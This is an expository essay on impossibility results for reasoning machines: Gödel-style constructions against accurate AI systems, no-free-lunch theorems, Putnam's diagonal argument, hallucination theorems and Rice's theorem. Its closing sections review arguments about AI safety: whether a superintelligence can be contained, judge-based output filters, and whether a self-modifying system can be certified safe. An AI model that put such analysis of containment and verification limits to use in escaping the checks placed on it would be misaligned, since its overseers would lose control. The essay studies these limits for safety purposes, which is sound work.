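If A outputs "well-behaved", line 2 makes the program loop forever, so A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never outputs "well-behaved" here, so the program always reaches line 3 and stops. This means the program is well-behaved, but A can't output that without making it false. "Not well-behaved" would be false too, so an accurate A has to output "don't know".

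Someone who trusts A can follow the reasoning in the last paragraph and conclude that the program is well-behaved, which solves a problem that A can't.

The simple version fails if A sometimes runs forever, because line 1 might never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this with a longer version that never runs A. It takes two inputs, a program P and a text T, where T is supposed to be a complete record of A's steps when A examined P:

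1. Check every step in T. If T isn't a valid record of A examining P, stop.
2. If T ends with A outputting "well-behaved", check that P accepts the pair (P, T) as an input. If it does, run P on (P, T) and return the result with the word "Not" in front of it.
3. If T ends in any other way, return 0.

Only the second line could run forever, because it runs P. But the program reaches that line only if A has classified P as well-behaved. If A is accurate, P stops on every input, and so does Gödel_program.

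If A classified Gödel_program itself as well-behaved, there would be a record T of A doing so. Suppose Gödel_program is then run with its own text and T as inputs. Because the record is valid, line 2 makes the program run itself on the same inputs and put "Not" in front of the result. Its output would have to be the same as its output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So an accurate A never classifies Gödel_program as well-behaved, and if A uses randomness, it can't have even a tiny chance of doing so.

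The printed lemma for this last step omits a condition it needs, that A is accurate. An inaccurate A could classify Gödel_program as well-behaved, and the program would then call itself forever without producing any output. A would be wrong, but there would be no contradiction. This doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only accurate systems.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that doesn't involve infinity, so the point about finite lives and finite contexts doesn't apply to it. Suppose the time limit is a trillion steps, and a program stops if A outputs "does not halt in the given time limit" about it and loops forever otherwise. If this program stopped within the limit, A would have made a false claim, so if A is accurate, the program doesn't stop in time. But A can't output this early, because the program would then stop within the limit. A therefore has to output "don't know"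 unless it runs for nearly a trillion steps, while a person who trusts A can work out the answer in a few lines.

Allowing A to be uncertain doesn't help it much. For any system that always stops and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones, one can construct a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system always abstains.

### Giving a machine the same assumption

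The person's advantage over A comes from one extra premise, that A is accurate. Without it, the person can prove only that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program is well-behaved, and A could prove that conditional too.

A second machine can use the premise just as well as a person can. Engineers could build a machine B that contains the statement "A is accurate" and enough logic to follow the proof. B would then output "well-behaved" for Gödel_program, and would be right for the same reason as the person. B doesn't even need to reason. A program that outputs "well-behaved" for this one input and "don't know" for everything else is accurate if A is, and it solves a problem that A can't, but it isn't a human-level reasoner.

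Engineers could also build the premise that A is accurate into the system, but the result would be a different system, A′, with its own Gödel_program. Panigrahy and Sharan make this point, and Lucas made a similar one about adding Gödel sentences to a machine. The premise can't safely refer to the system that uses it, because if A assumed its own accuracy and answered accordingly, it would falsely call its own Gödel_program well-behaved.

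So the theorem shows a difference between a system and any outsider, human or machine, who correctly trusts it.

Trusting A is also risky. If A wrongly calls a program well-behaved when it loops forever on an input that Gödel_program would give it, Gödel_program can loop too. People who trusted A would still follow the same proof and wrongly conclude that Gödel_program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan note that trust may rest on incomplete evidence or wrong assumptions. Their theorem assumes that A is accurate, so the people in it are right, but they might have no way to check.

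This makes the definition of human-level reasoning depend on what people assume. If everyone stopped trusting A, nobody could use this proof to solve Gödel_program, and the theorem would no longer show that A falls short of people, even though A had not changed.

### Turning the construction on a person

Suppose Maria is asked to classify programs, she never makes a false claim, and some program can simulate her. The prover can then write a Gödel_program with Maria in place of A. If she called it well-behaved, she would be wrong, so she never does. Her colleague Tom trusts her, and can therefore prove that the program is well-behaved. By the theorem's definitions, Maria is accurate and trusted, so she isn't a human-level reasoner.

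This absurd-sounding result follows from the definition, which requires a single system to solve every problem that any human can provably solve. If human reasoning is computable, no accurate person whom others trust could meet that standard. Maria can't meet it by trusting herself, because answering on that basis would make her inaccurate.

If no program can simulate Maria, nobody can write this Gödel_program, but a much simpler question has the same effect: "Will you answer No to this question?" If Maria answers "Yes", she is wrong because she didn't answer "No", and if she answers "No", she is wrong because she did. If she says "I don't know", the correct answer is "No", which Tom can give but she can't. This works on any person, computable or not, and on any chatbot.

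Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition with an analogy to chess. If most human players could easily solve certain positions that a supposedly human-level system struggled with, it would be fair to say that the system lacked something. However, a chess position is the same problem for everyone, whereas Gödel_program contains a description of the particular system it is written to defeat. A corresponding version would exist for each person who can be simulated.

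They write that human reasoning is "resource-bounded and error-prone", and they don't claim that people are better reasoners overall. They say their goal is only to show that some problems separate accurate, trusted systems from humans. They also distinguish their result from Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, because it doesn't apply to AI systems that are inaccurate or that nobody trusts.

They also acknowledge that the result concerns worst cases, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that programs which refer to the system judging them may not be far-fetched once AI systems are used for many purposes. For example, a company might ask an AI system to check software that calls the same system. Most such software wouldn't be written to contradict its checker, so the theorem doesn't imply that the checker would fail on it.

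## The comparison with no-free-lunch theorems

Machine learning researchers have argued since the 1990s about a similar set of results, the no-free-lunch theorems. According to these theorems, all methods of learning from data have the same average error if every possible world counts equally. Some people read them as proof that nobody can build a general-purpose learner. Others reply that the average includes countless worlds unlike ours, and that the same reasoning would rule out human intelligence.

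### Four questions and three boxes

In supervised learning, a program studies examples with their correct labels and then labels new cases. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared all possible ways of doing this. For any two learning algorithms A and B,

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B).

Here d is the training data, Φ is the error on cases outside d, and E is an average that gives every possible set of correct labels the same weight.

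Suppose there are four yes-or-no questions, and a learner has seen that the answers to the first two are both "yes". The answers to the third and fourth could be any of four combinations. The table gives the number of right answers for each pair of guesses.

| Guesses | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
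| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every learner gets half the unseen questions right, averaged over the four truths, because each unseen answer is "yes" in two of them and "no" in the other two, whatever the first two answers were. A learner that expects "yes" to continue therefore does no better than one that expects it to stop.

The theorem assumes that the learner has to guess. If it replies "I don't know" to both questions, it makes no false statement, whichever of the four possible combinations of answers is true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) note in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorems do not necessarily hold for other ways of measuring error.

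They also give an example in which all prediction methods have the same distribution of mistakes, not just the same average. Somebody eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each day, from the days before, whether it will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

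A companion theorem covers search, where a program looks for the best item in a finite collection by examining items one at a time. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₂).

The sum runs over every possible problem f, meaning every way of assigning values to the items, and d_m^y is the list of values the algorithm finds in its first m looks. Suppose three boxes each contain a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher may choose each box based on what the earlier ones contained. Whatever the method, the searcher finds a coin in the first box opened in four arrangements, not until the second in two, not until the third in one, and not at all in the remaining arrangement, where every box is empty.

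### The argument about general intelligence

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better and better AI systems. Chollet wrote that "general" intelligence does not exist, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

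Chollet's argument is better than simply citing the theorem. A learner succeeds on cases it has not seen only if its built-in assumptions suit its surroundings. Octopuses and people, for example, are each good at their own way of life. If all intelligence is specialised like this, it makes little sense to imagine a machine whose problem-solving ability grows without limit, whatever its situation. Chollet deliberately applies the theorem to people, so the fact that it covers them is no objection to his argument.

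Yudkowsky answers that some specialisations are much broader than others. Natural selection never prepared people to walk on the Moon, but they can do it because the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to guide them. Neither people nor octopuses can do better than chance in every possible world, which is the kind of generality the theorem rules out, yet people can solve a far wider range of problems. A machine could be broader than people in the same way, so the theorem gives no reason to think machines must stop near the human level.

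Yudkowsky also explains why the equal weighting matters. If you think every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, you will still give heads a probability of one half after seeing a thousand heads in a row, since a thousand heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by giving heads a probability of (M+1)/(M+N+2) after M heads and N tails, so its predictions adjust to a biased coin, whichever way the bias goes. If the coin is fair, the probability soon settles near one half, and the rule predicts almost as well as equal weighting does.

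The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and wrote that citing it in discussions of AI's limits is "not a promising sign". Critics of the hallucination theorems make a similar complaint.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measured how much our world differs from the theorem's average world. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Nearly all random data are incompressible. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least 100 bits shorter than itself is below one in 10²⁹. But neural networks could greatly compress the labels in standard photograph collections and in many data tables. Networks designed for images also learned from tables about airline delays and advertising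 clicks, which suggests that very different subjects share some structure.

This is strong evidence against Chollet's use of the theorem, because Chollet makes a claim about machines in our world. It does not answer Wolpert (2020), who denies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems advocate equal weighting, and treats the weighting as a tool for working out what else one has to assume. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning methods on data held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors, whereas anti-cross-validation picks the one with the most. Without some assumption about the world, nobody can prove that cross-validation is better.

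Wolpert adds that the world could be non-uniform in a way that favours anti-cross-validation, so non-uniformity alone is not enough to favour cross-validation. If we weight all the possible non-uniform distributions equally, he argues, the two methods tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this applies the same unexplained weighting to the distributions themselves. They describe equal weighting as, in effect, an assumption that learning is impossible, and think Wolpert should have to justify it.

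They accept a weaker claim, which does not rely on an average, that every learning algorithm that works from data alone performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well. They think this is true in most standard settings but not alarming, because many algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. If the model contains a good rule and there are enough data, choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the data will probably find a rule nearly as good. This justifies the algorithm relative to the model, but the user still has to defend the model for each application.

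Some philosophers take this approach to David Hume's doubts about learning from experience. Hume thought that every such inference relies on the principle that nature is uniform. Elliott Sober objected that this reverses two quantifiers, since the fact that every inference needs some assumption doesn't imply that they all need the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that each local assumption still needs a defence, so the sceptical problem remains.

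### Putnam's diagonal argument

The closest ancestor of the hallucination theorems is Putnam's 1963 proof against Carnap's inductive logic, which tried to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam argued that a correct definition would amount to a design for the cleverest possible learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions that Putnam thought such a machine should meet:

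1. If the observations follow a computable pattern, the machine eventually gives each next observation a probability above one half, and goes on doing so.
2. The machine's own method is computable. (Putnam's version is weaker. It requires only that we can compute how many confirming observations would push the probability above one half.)

No method meets both conditions. Against Laplace's rule, for example, the prover calculates the rule's probability for heads before each toss, then makes the toss tails if that probability is above one half and heads otherwise.

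- Before any toss, heads has probability 1/2, so the first toss is heads.
- After one head, heads has probability 2/3, so the next toss is tails.
- After one of each, it is back to 1/2, so the next toss is heads.
- After two heads and one tail, it is 3/5, so the next toss is tails.

The result is heads, tails, heads, tails, forever. Laplace's rule never gives the actual next toss a probability above one half, although a child would spot the pattern. Yudkowsky uses this sequence to illustrate what people can learn and Laplace's rule can't. A rule that could detect alternation would predict this sequence, but the same procedure would produce another computable sequence that the new rule fails to predict.

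Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by using what he calls the hypothetico-deductive method. People propose theories over time, and everyone uses the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If somebody ever proposes the true theory, people using this method eventually accept it and keep it. Putnam found the alternative undignified because it meant that science "could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

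Sterkenburg finds that the two approaches are "in the exact same predicament". The guarantee for scientists holds only if somebody proposes the true theory. Once we specify how the proposals arise, we have a definite method, and if it is computable, there is a computable pattern for which nobody ever proposes the right theory. If we leave this unspecified, we are comparing a general strategy with a particular machine. Carnap's approach is also a general strategy, and it too could be open to new suggestions.

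This is the substitution test applied to Putnam's proof. Sterkenburg concludes that the result is wider than Putnam thought and that it still refutes any claim to have a universal learning machine.

A serious candidate comes from an approach Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which leads to a predictor that takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computable predictor. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg gives a guarantee for such averages. The standard penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If a predictor has weight w in the average, the average's total penalty exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w, however long the sequence is. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits.

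However, this average is not computable, so nobody could run it as a predictor. Solomonoff's approach, in the precise form Leonid Levin later gave it, weakens the second condition to try to avoid Putnam's proof, but Sterkenburg argues that the proof applies to that version too.

### From all worlds to one bad world

The table of guesses contains both kinds of result. Every row has the same average, which is the no-free-lunch theorem. Every row also contains one 0, in the column where the truth is the opposite of both guesses, and this is the column used in the diagonal argument. If a learner's average error over all truths is one half, its error on some truth must be at least one half, so the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner does badly on some truth. The converse is false, because a high error on one truth doesn't determine the error on the others.

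| Result | Truth or truths in question | Guaranteed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wolpert's theorem | All possible truths, equally weighted | Half of unseen yes-or-no questions wrong on average |
| Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker statement | At least one truth for each learner | Poor performance where another learner does well |
| Putnam's argument | At least one computable sequence for each computable learner | Never settles on the right predictions |
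| Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues | At least one computable truth for each computable model | At least one wrong answer at every stage of training |

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model hallucinates if it gives at least one wrong answer at each stage of training. Most possible ground truths produce such errors, even if they weren't constructed to defeat the model. If 100 yes-or-no questions remain unseen, for example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and the model's answers match only one of them.

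With infinitely many questions, the prover could choose each true answer by tossing a coin, without a diagonal construction. At any given stage of training, the chance that a model is right about every unseen question is then zero. There are only countably many computable models, each with countably many stages, so with probability one the same set of coin-tossed answers makes every model err at every stage. But, also with probability one, no program can compute those answers. The diagonal argument adds a set of true answers that causes errors and that some program can compute.

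This affects which replies to the no-free-lunch theorems carry over to the hallucination theorems. The reply that our world has patterns rules out a truth chosen by coin tosses, but not one constructed by diagonalization. If a program of fixed length produces endless answers, a long enough list of them is highly compressible, like the real data that Goldblum and colleagues measured. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails, for example, is extremely regular.

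A critic of the hallucination theorems therefore needs to argue, more specifically, that the truths people ask about don't depend on what the answering system would say. That is plausible for questions about capital cities and court cases, but false for questions about programs that run the system and do the opposite of what it predicts. Carnap made a similar argument against Putnam, one of whose examples was the law that every prime-numbered object in a sequence is red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that ordinary scientific methods could establish it, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to establish it too.

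If someone infers from the no-free-lunch theorems that no machine can be as versatile as a person, the reply that the same argument would rule out human intelligence is decisive, because people exist. A similar reply to the hallucination theorems, that they would also apply to people, does not refute them, because people do make false statements.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of learning applies almost unchanged to hallucination. They argue that a learner is justified relative to a set of candidate rules. Similarly, in Theorem E3 of Xu and colleagues, a model eventually makes no errors if the truth belongs to a set that a program can list. In both cases, the remaining question is whether the set is right.

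Suzuki and colleagues use the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, which does not involve computability, for the statistical side of their argument. If the training examples cover no more than half of the possible questions, then for any learner there is some set of correct answers on which its expected error is above a quarter, although another learner would make no mistakes. This is why their argument requires so much data when a learner can assume nothing about the correct answers. Their proof that hallucinations can become rare does not contradict Wolpert, who counts errors only on unseen questions. They count errors on whatever users ask, and after enough training, users seldom ask anything unseen.

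### Bowen Xu's open-world argument

Bowen Xu, who rejects the adversarial worlds of the diagonal proofs, uses no-free-lunch reasoning to reach the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable by another route:

1. A language model is a function from input text to output text, which it learns from a finite set of examples.
2. Many inputs are not in the examples, so the model has to generalise.
3. By the no-free-lunch theorem, we cannot call one way of generalising better than another without an assumption about the cases to come.
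4. In an open world, with unlimited time, space and tasks, nobody can guarantee that future cases will resemble past ones.
5. So some errors of generalisation are unavoidable.

Xu separates these errors from two others. Someone who learned that China's capital is Chang'an has outdated knowledge, which Xu does not count as hallucination. A model that contradicts its training data has a false memory, like the many people who remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Xu calls this Type I hallucination and thinks engineers can correct it, since the training data are finite. Type II is false generalisation, as when people inferred from limited observations that the Earth was the centre of the universe. Xu thinks no amount of training can rule this out.

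The third step requires only Hume's point that past success does not guarantee future success, which is a weaker claim than the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide at all, and Xu says the open world is not like that, because nobody could adapt to it. Xu cites the 1997 theorem about search, though the one about learning fits better.

The fifth step does not follow as stated, because an error that nobody can rule out may still never happen. The inference works with an added premise about how often models fail. For example, if each new question carried an independent 1% chance of error, a model would almost certainly make a mistake within 1,000 questions. That premise comes from observing models, not from no-free-lunch reasoning.

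Xu agrees that people also make Type II errors, and argues that we should tolerate hallucinations as we tolerate human illusions, while designing systems whose mistakes people can understand. The triviality objection therefore applies to the explanation that a system hallucinates because it has to generalise. The need to generalise doesn't explain why a chatbot is less reliable than a careful person, or determine how much error we should tolerate.

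But Xu's argument does not cover every finite reasoner, because a database that only returns its stored records never generalises and so never makes a Type II error. The argument distinguishes systems that go beyond their records from those that don't, whereas Theorem 3 makes no such distinction if "I don't know" counts as an error.

Xu argues similarly against using a second model to detect hallucinations. The detector must generalise to new cases, so it is fallible as well. It could avoid approving anything false by rejecting everything it hasn't seen, but then the two models together would act as a database. Engineers have to choose how much coverage to give up, and Xu's argument does not help them choose.

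### Learning from true sentences alone

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) asks whether a model could learn to avoid false statements if all its training data were true. It treats a generative model as a probability distribution over sentences. The set T contains the factual sentences, and the hallucination rate is the probability that the model produces a sentence outside T. A learner receives n random sentences, all from T, and outputs a model.

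In their simplest example, the learner chooses between only two models. Suppose one model always writes that the poet Ruiz was born in Spain, and the other always writes that Ruiz was born in Chile. The training data consist of true sentences about chemistry. The learner must pick one of them at least half the time, and the prover makes that model's claim false and the other's true. So in at least half of its training runs, the learner ends up with a model that always hallucinates, though it could have picked one that never does.

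Wu and colleagues admit that this is fairly pathological, since the data are irrelevant to the choice. Their Theorem 1 removes this feature by using numbers between 0 and 1 in place of sentences:

1. One model picks numbers at random from the lower half of the range, and the other from the upper half.
2. In the first possible world, every number in the lower half is a fact, but in the upper half only a finite scattering of numbers are facts. The second world is the reverse.
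3. In both worlds, half of the training data come from each half of the range.
4. If the scattering has far more than 2n² members, a sample of n numbers probably contains no repeats. The data then look the same in both worlds.

The learner can't distinguish the possible worlds, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong model more than a third of the time. That model hallucinates with probability one, because a random choice from a continuous range almost never matches one of finitely many facts.

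The proof doesn't use computability, so the learner could be a person with unlimited intelligence. A librarian who had to choose between two biographies of Ruiz after reading only chemistry textbooks would be in the same position. The triviality objection applies to this impossibility result, which isn't specific to language models.

The other half of the paper is harder to dismiss, because it separates learners that can avoid the problem from those that can't. If the learner may output any distribution, it can copy its training sentences and never hallucinate, but then it produces nothing new. To do better, it needs prior knowledge about which sets of sentences could be the facts. Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues shows that it is sufficient for these candidate sets to have a finite VC-dimension, which is the largest number of items that the candidates can divide into true and false in every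 possible way.

For example, suppose the sentences are numbers, and the true ones are all the numbers up to some unknown limit. For any one number, some limits make it true and others make it false, but for any two numbers, no limit makes the larger one true and the smaller one false. The VC-dimension is therefore one. A learner that has seen 12, 41 and 70 can safely produce 55, which was not in its data, because every limit that fits the data is at least 70. In general, the learner keeps every candidate set that contains all the training sentences, and outputs the most informative distribution that, for each of these sets, would almost never produce a sentence outside it.

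The learner needs a number of examples at most proportional to (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC-dimension, ε the hallucination rate and δ the failure probability. Wu and colleagues note that their method is not computationally efficient. It also assumes that the learner can output any distribution. If the learner must instead choose from a fixed list of models, as engineers do when they settle on an architecture, prior knowledge of the facts may not be enough. One of their examples has two candidate sets of 100 facts, which share one fact, and two models, each of which picks at random from one set. If the training data only repeat the shared fact, the learner may choose a model that is wrong 99% of the time.

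They also prove that some sets of facts take many examples to learn with any method. Their worst case has one known fact and 2d other sentences, exactly half of which are true, with no pattern to indicate which half. If d is a million, a learner needs more than two million examples to produce as much new material as its source while keeping its hallucination rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Birthdays of obscure people are a little like this, since knowing one doesn't help you predict another. The rules of arithmetic are at the other extreme. People ask chatbots about both kinds of fact, and nobody knows the VC-dimension of the mixture.

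## The comparison with Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The theorem covers every program that examines other programs, much as the hallucination theorems cover every program that answers questions. The no-free-lunch theorems and Putnam's proof, by contrast, are about predicting the world.

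A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For Rice's theorem to apply, the property must also concern which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Answers 'Lima' when asked for the capital of Peru" is a property of this kind, but "Has fewer than 100 lines" isn't, and a program can check it by counting lines.

### The proof for one property

Suppose somebody has written a program, Checker, that reads the text of any program and always reports correctly whether that program answers "Lima" to the question about Peru. Anyone could then use Checker to solve the halting problem:

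1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q. Whatever the question, Q runs P on x, discards the result and then prints "Lima".
3. Give the text of Q to Checker.

If P stops on x, Q reaches its last step and prints "Lima". If P runs forever on x, Q never prints anything. Checker's verdict on Q therefore settles whether P stops on x, for any P and x. Turing showed that no program can do this, so Checker can't exist. (Nobody has to run Q, so it doesn't matter that Q might never finish.)

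The same proof works for any other property that a program with no output lacks, as long as Q's last step behaves like some program that has the property. If a program with no output has the property, as it does with never giving a false answer, Q's last step should break the property instead, for example by printing the false answer "Cusco". A verdict that Q never answers falsely then means that P runs forever.

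### One method for all programs

Rice described the result as the absence of any "effective general method", and added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The order of "for every" and "there is" matters here too. For every checker, there is a program that it misjudges or never reaches a verdict on, but there is no program on which every checker fails. For any given program and property, either a checker that always replies "yes" or one that always replies "no" is right.

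A lucky correct answer isn't a proof, though, and any given proof method fails on some individual programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a system can be safe even though the formal framework chosen to reason about it can't prove this. For example, a program could go through every proof in Peano arithmetic and print "Cusco" only if it found a proof that 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program never prints anything, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove that. A stronger system can prove it. Programs like this are rare unless someone writes one deliberately.

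Rice's paper also contains an asymmetry that matters for testing. It is possible to list every program that ever prints the number 7 by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and noting each one that prints a 7, but no method can list every program that never does. Similarly, a tester who can recognise misbehaviour and keeps testing will eventually find any that a program is capable of, but no amount of good behaviour proves that the program will never misbehave.

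An engineer who wants a guarantee can still prove the property for a particular program, or accept only programs from a restricted class for which the property is decidable. A checker can also reply "unknown" when it can't tell, just as a question-answering system can avoid errors by abstaining.

### Verified software

Type checkers, which are part of many programming languages, take the last of these options. They reject any program that they can't show to be free of certain mistakes, such as adding a number to a word. They also reject a program that would make the mistake only if 2+2 were 5. Programmers accept this because they would rather rewrite a harmless line than miss a harmful one.

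More ambitious tools work on the same principle. An analyser is sound if it never approves a faulty program, and incomplete if it sometimes raises a false alarm about a good one. In 2003 a French analyser called Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. Its developers had designed it for this type of software, and it would have raised many false alarms about a word processor.

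For the most critical software, people write the proof themselves and a computer checks it. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The team proved that the C code always does what a formal specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of lower-level code work correctly. They could do this because they designed the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that would have made it harder.

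Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France did the same for a compiler, CompCert, which translates C into machine code. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had fed random programs to many compilers and found errors in every one, but the errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

These examples don't contradict Rice's theorem, because neither Astrée nor the seL4 proof has to cover every possible program. The examples do refute the claim that the theorem makes software impossible to verify.

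### Arguments about AI safety

That claim has reappeared in discussions of AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) ask whether people could safely confine a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a test that can decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. They write a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and afterwards does something harmful. It causes harm exactly when T stops on I, so the test would solve the halting problem. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

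If we apply the substitution test from the hallucination debate and replace "harms people" with "deletes a file", the same proof shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will delete a file. Alfonseca and colleagues do assume that a superintelligence can run any program, but so can a laptop, apart from its finite memory. The limit in the proof has applied to laptops for decades, and file permissions still stop programs from deleting things they shouldn't.

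File permissions work because they don't depend on predicting anything. The controller in the paper must allow a program to run if and only if the program is harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious controller that blocks every program it can't show to be harmless. This controller would block some harmless programs, including the one in the proof whenever T runs forever. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best we can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, which is true only if blocking a harmless program counts as an error.

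(Rice's theorem itself also fits harm less well than it fits wrong answers. Two programs can compute the same outputs while one of them overheats the machine, so harm isn't purely a matter of what a program computes. The direct argument from the halting problem avoids this difficulty, because it builds the harmful action into the program.)

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the appeal to verified software and reply that only highly restricted programs can be verified, whereas a superintelligence would run programs in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as input. The point about languages is weak, since C is also a general-purpose language. The point about the world is much stronger. The seL4 team could write down what a kernel should do, but nobody has a formal specification of "don't harm people", and nobody designs a neural network line by line with a proof in mind.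 These are serious obstacles, but neither comes from Rice's theorem.

The LessWrong discussion *design implement and verify* contains the objection that the argument "proves too much", because it would seem to rule out useful software. Programmers develop a program together with their reasons for thinking it will work, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to find out what it does. Another commenter objects that this account also proves too much, since people understood Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors long before there were computers to run it. That example supports the case against the strong reading of Rice's theorem, because Euclid's algorithm is a program that has been proved correct. But the point about design applies less well to today's language models, because their developers mostly start with a trained network and then try to find out what it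 does.

Computer science teachers also use the theorem this way. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends applying it to automated code review, content moderation and the verification of "aligned" AI, on the grounds that their guarantees "can never be total". It suggests asking students which products make claims that would require deciding a property of arbitrary programs. This is a good exercise for code review, where a company might advertise a tool that finds every bug in any program without false alarms. It is a poor fit for content moderation, because a moderator judges whether a post is abusive, and a post isn't a program. Moderation is difficult because people disagree about abuse and context matters.

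Großmann (2026) makes a more careful case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, citing undecidability against any general procedure for certifying alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves as people intend. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The more practical worry is that verification can take too much computation even when it is possible. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take time exponential in the network's size. For one simplified kind of transformer, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can itself grow exponentially. These are also worst-case results, and verifying the Airbus software would have been hopeless too if its code had been arbitrary. But a large trained network resembles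 arbitrary code more than flight software does.

### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. They define alignment using a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and either approves or disapproves. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input.

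If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of L bits, an auditor can try all 2^L inputs and check each output with the judge. This is possible in theory, but even at 300 bits, about 38 characters, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless standard reply. The resulting system is aligned by construction, whatever the original was like. The original must still stop, because otherwise there might never be an output to judge.

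The filter is the best idea in the paper, and it shows that the undecidability of alignment has little to do with how hard alignment is to achieve. With the filter, all the difficulty is in writing the judge, as the paper acknowledges.

Their more general statement, that guaranteed halting "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties", holds if there are finitely many inputs but not if there are infinitely many. Rice had already shown in 1953 that no general method can decide non-trivial properties of the set of outputs, even for programs that always stop. Take any program P and build a chatbot that responds to the n-th question on some endless list by running P for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the chatbot says that the capital of Peru is Cusco. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The chatbot always answers, but it makes the false claim at some point if and only if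 P stops.

Melo and colleagues warn that a language model with a fixed limit on its output always stops, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might not. They propose a step counter, which would certainly work. They also propose giving the system a utility function, U = R − C, where R is the reward for what it achieves and C is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. But this makes a system stop only if it really pursues that function, and Melo and colleagues themselves say it is undecidable whether an arbitrary system implements the objective its designers specified.

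In reply to them, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a fixed finite machine is decidable but argues that an advanced system may modify itself, so a guarantee has to cover whatever finite machine it becomes. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless it has stopped changing its behaviour.

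A system with a fixed amount of memory remains a finite machine even if it rewrites its own program, because it stores each new version in the same memory. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion makes a similar point, that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to programs that fit in the universe. The system's properties are therefore decidable in principle, but the number of states is too large for the check to be feasible. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the system can keep acquiring hardware without limit.

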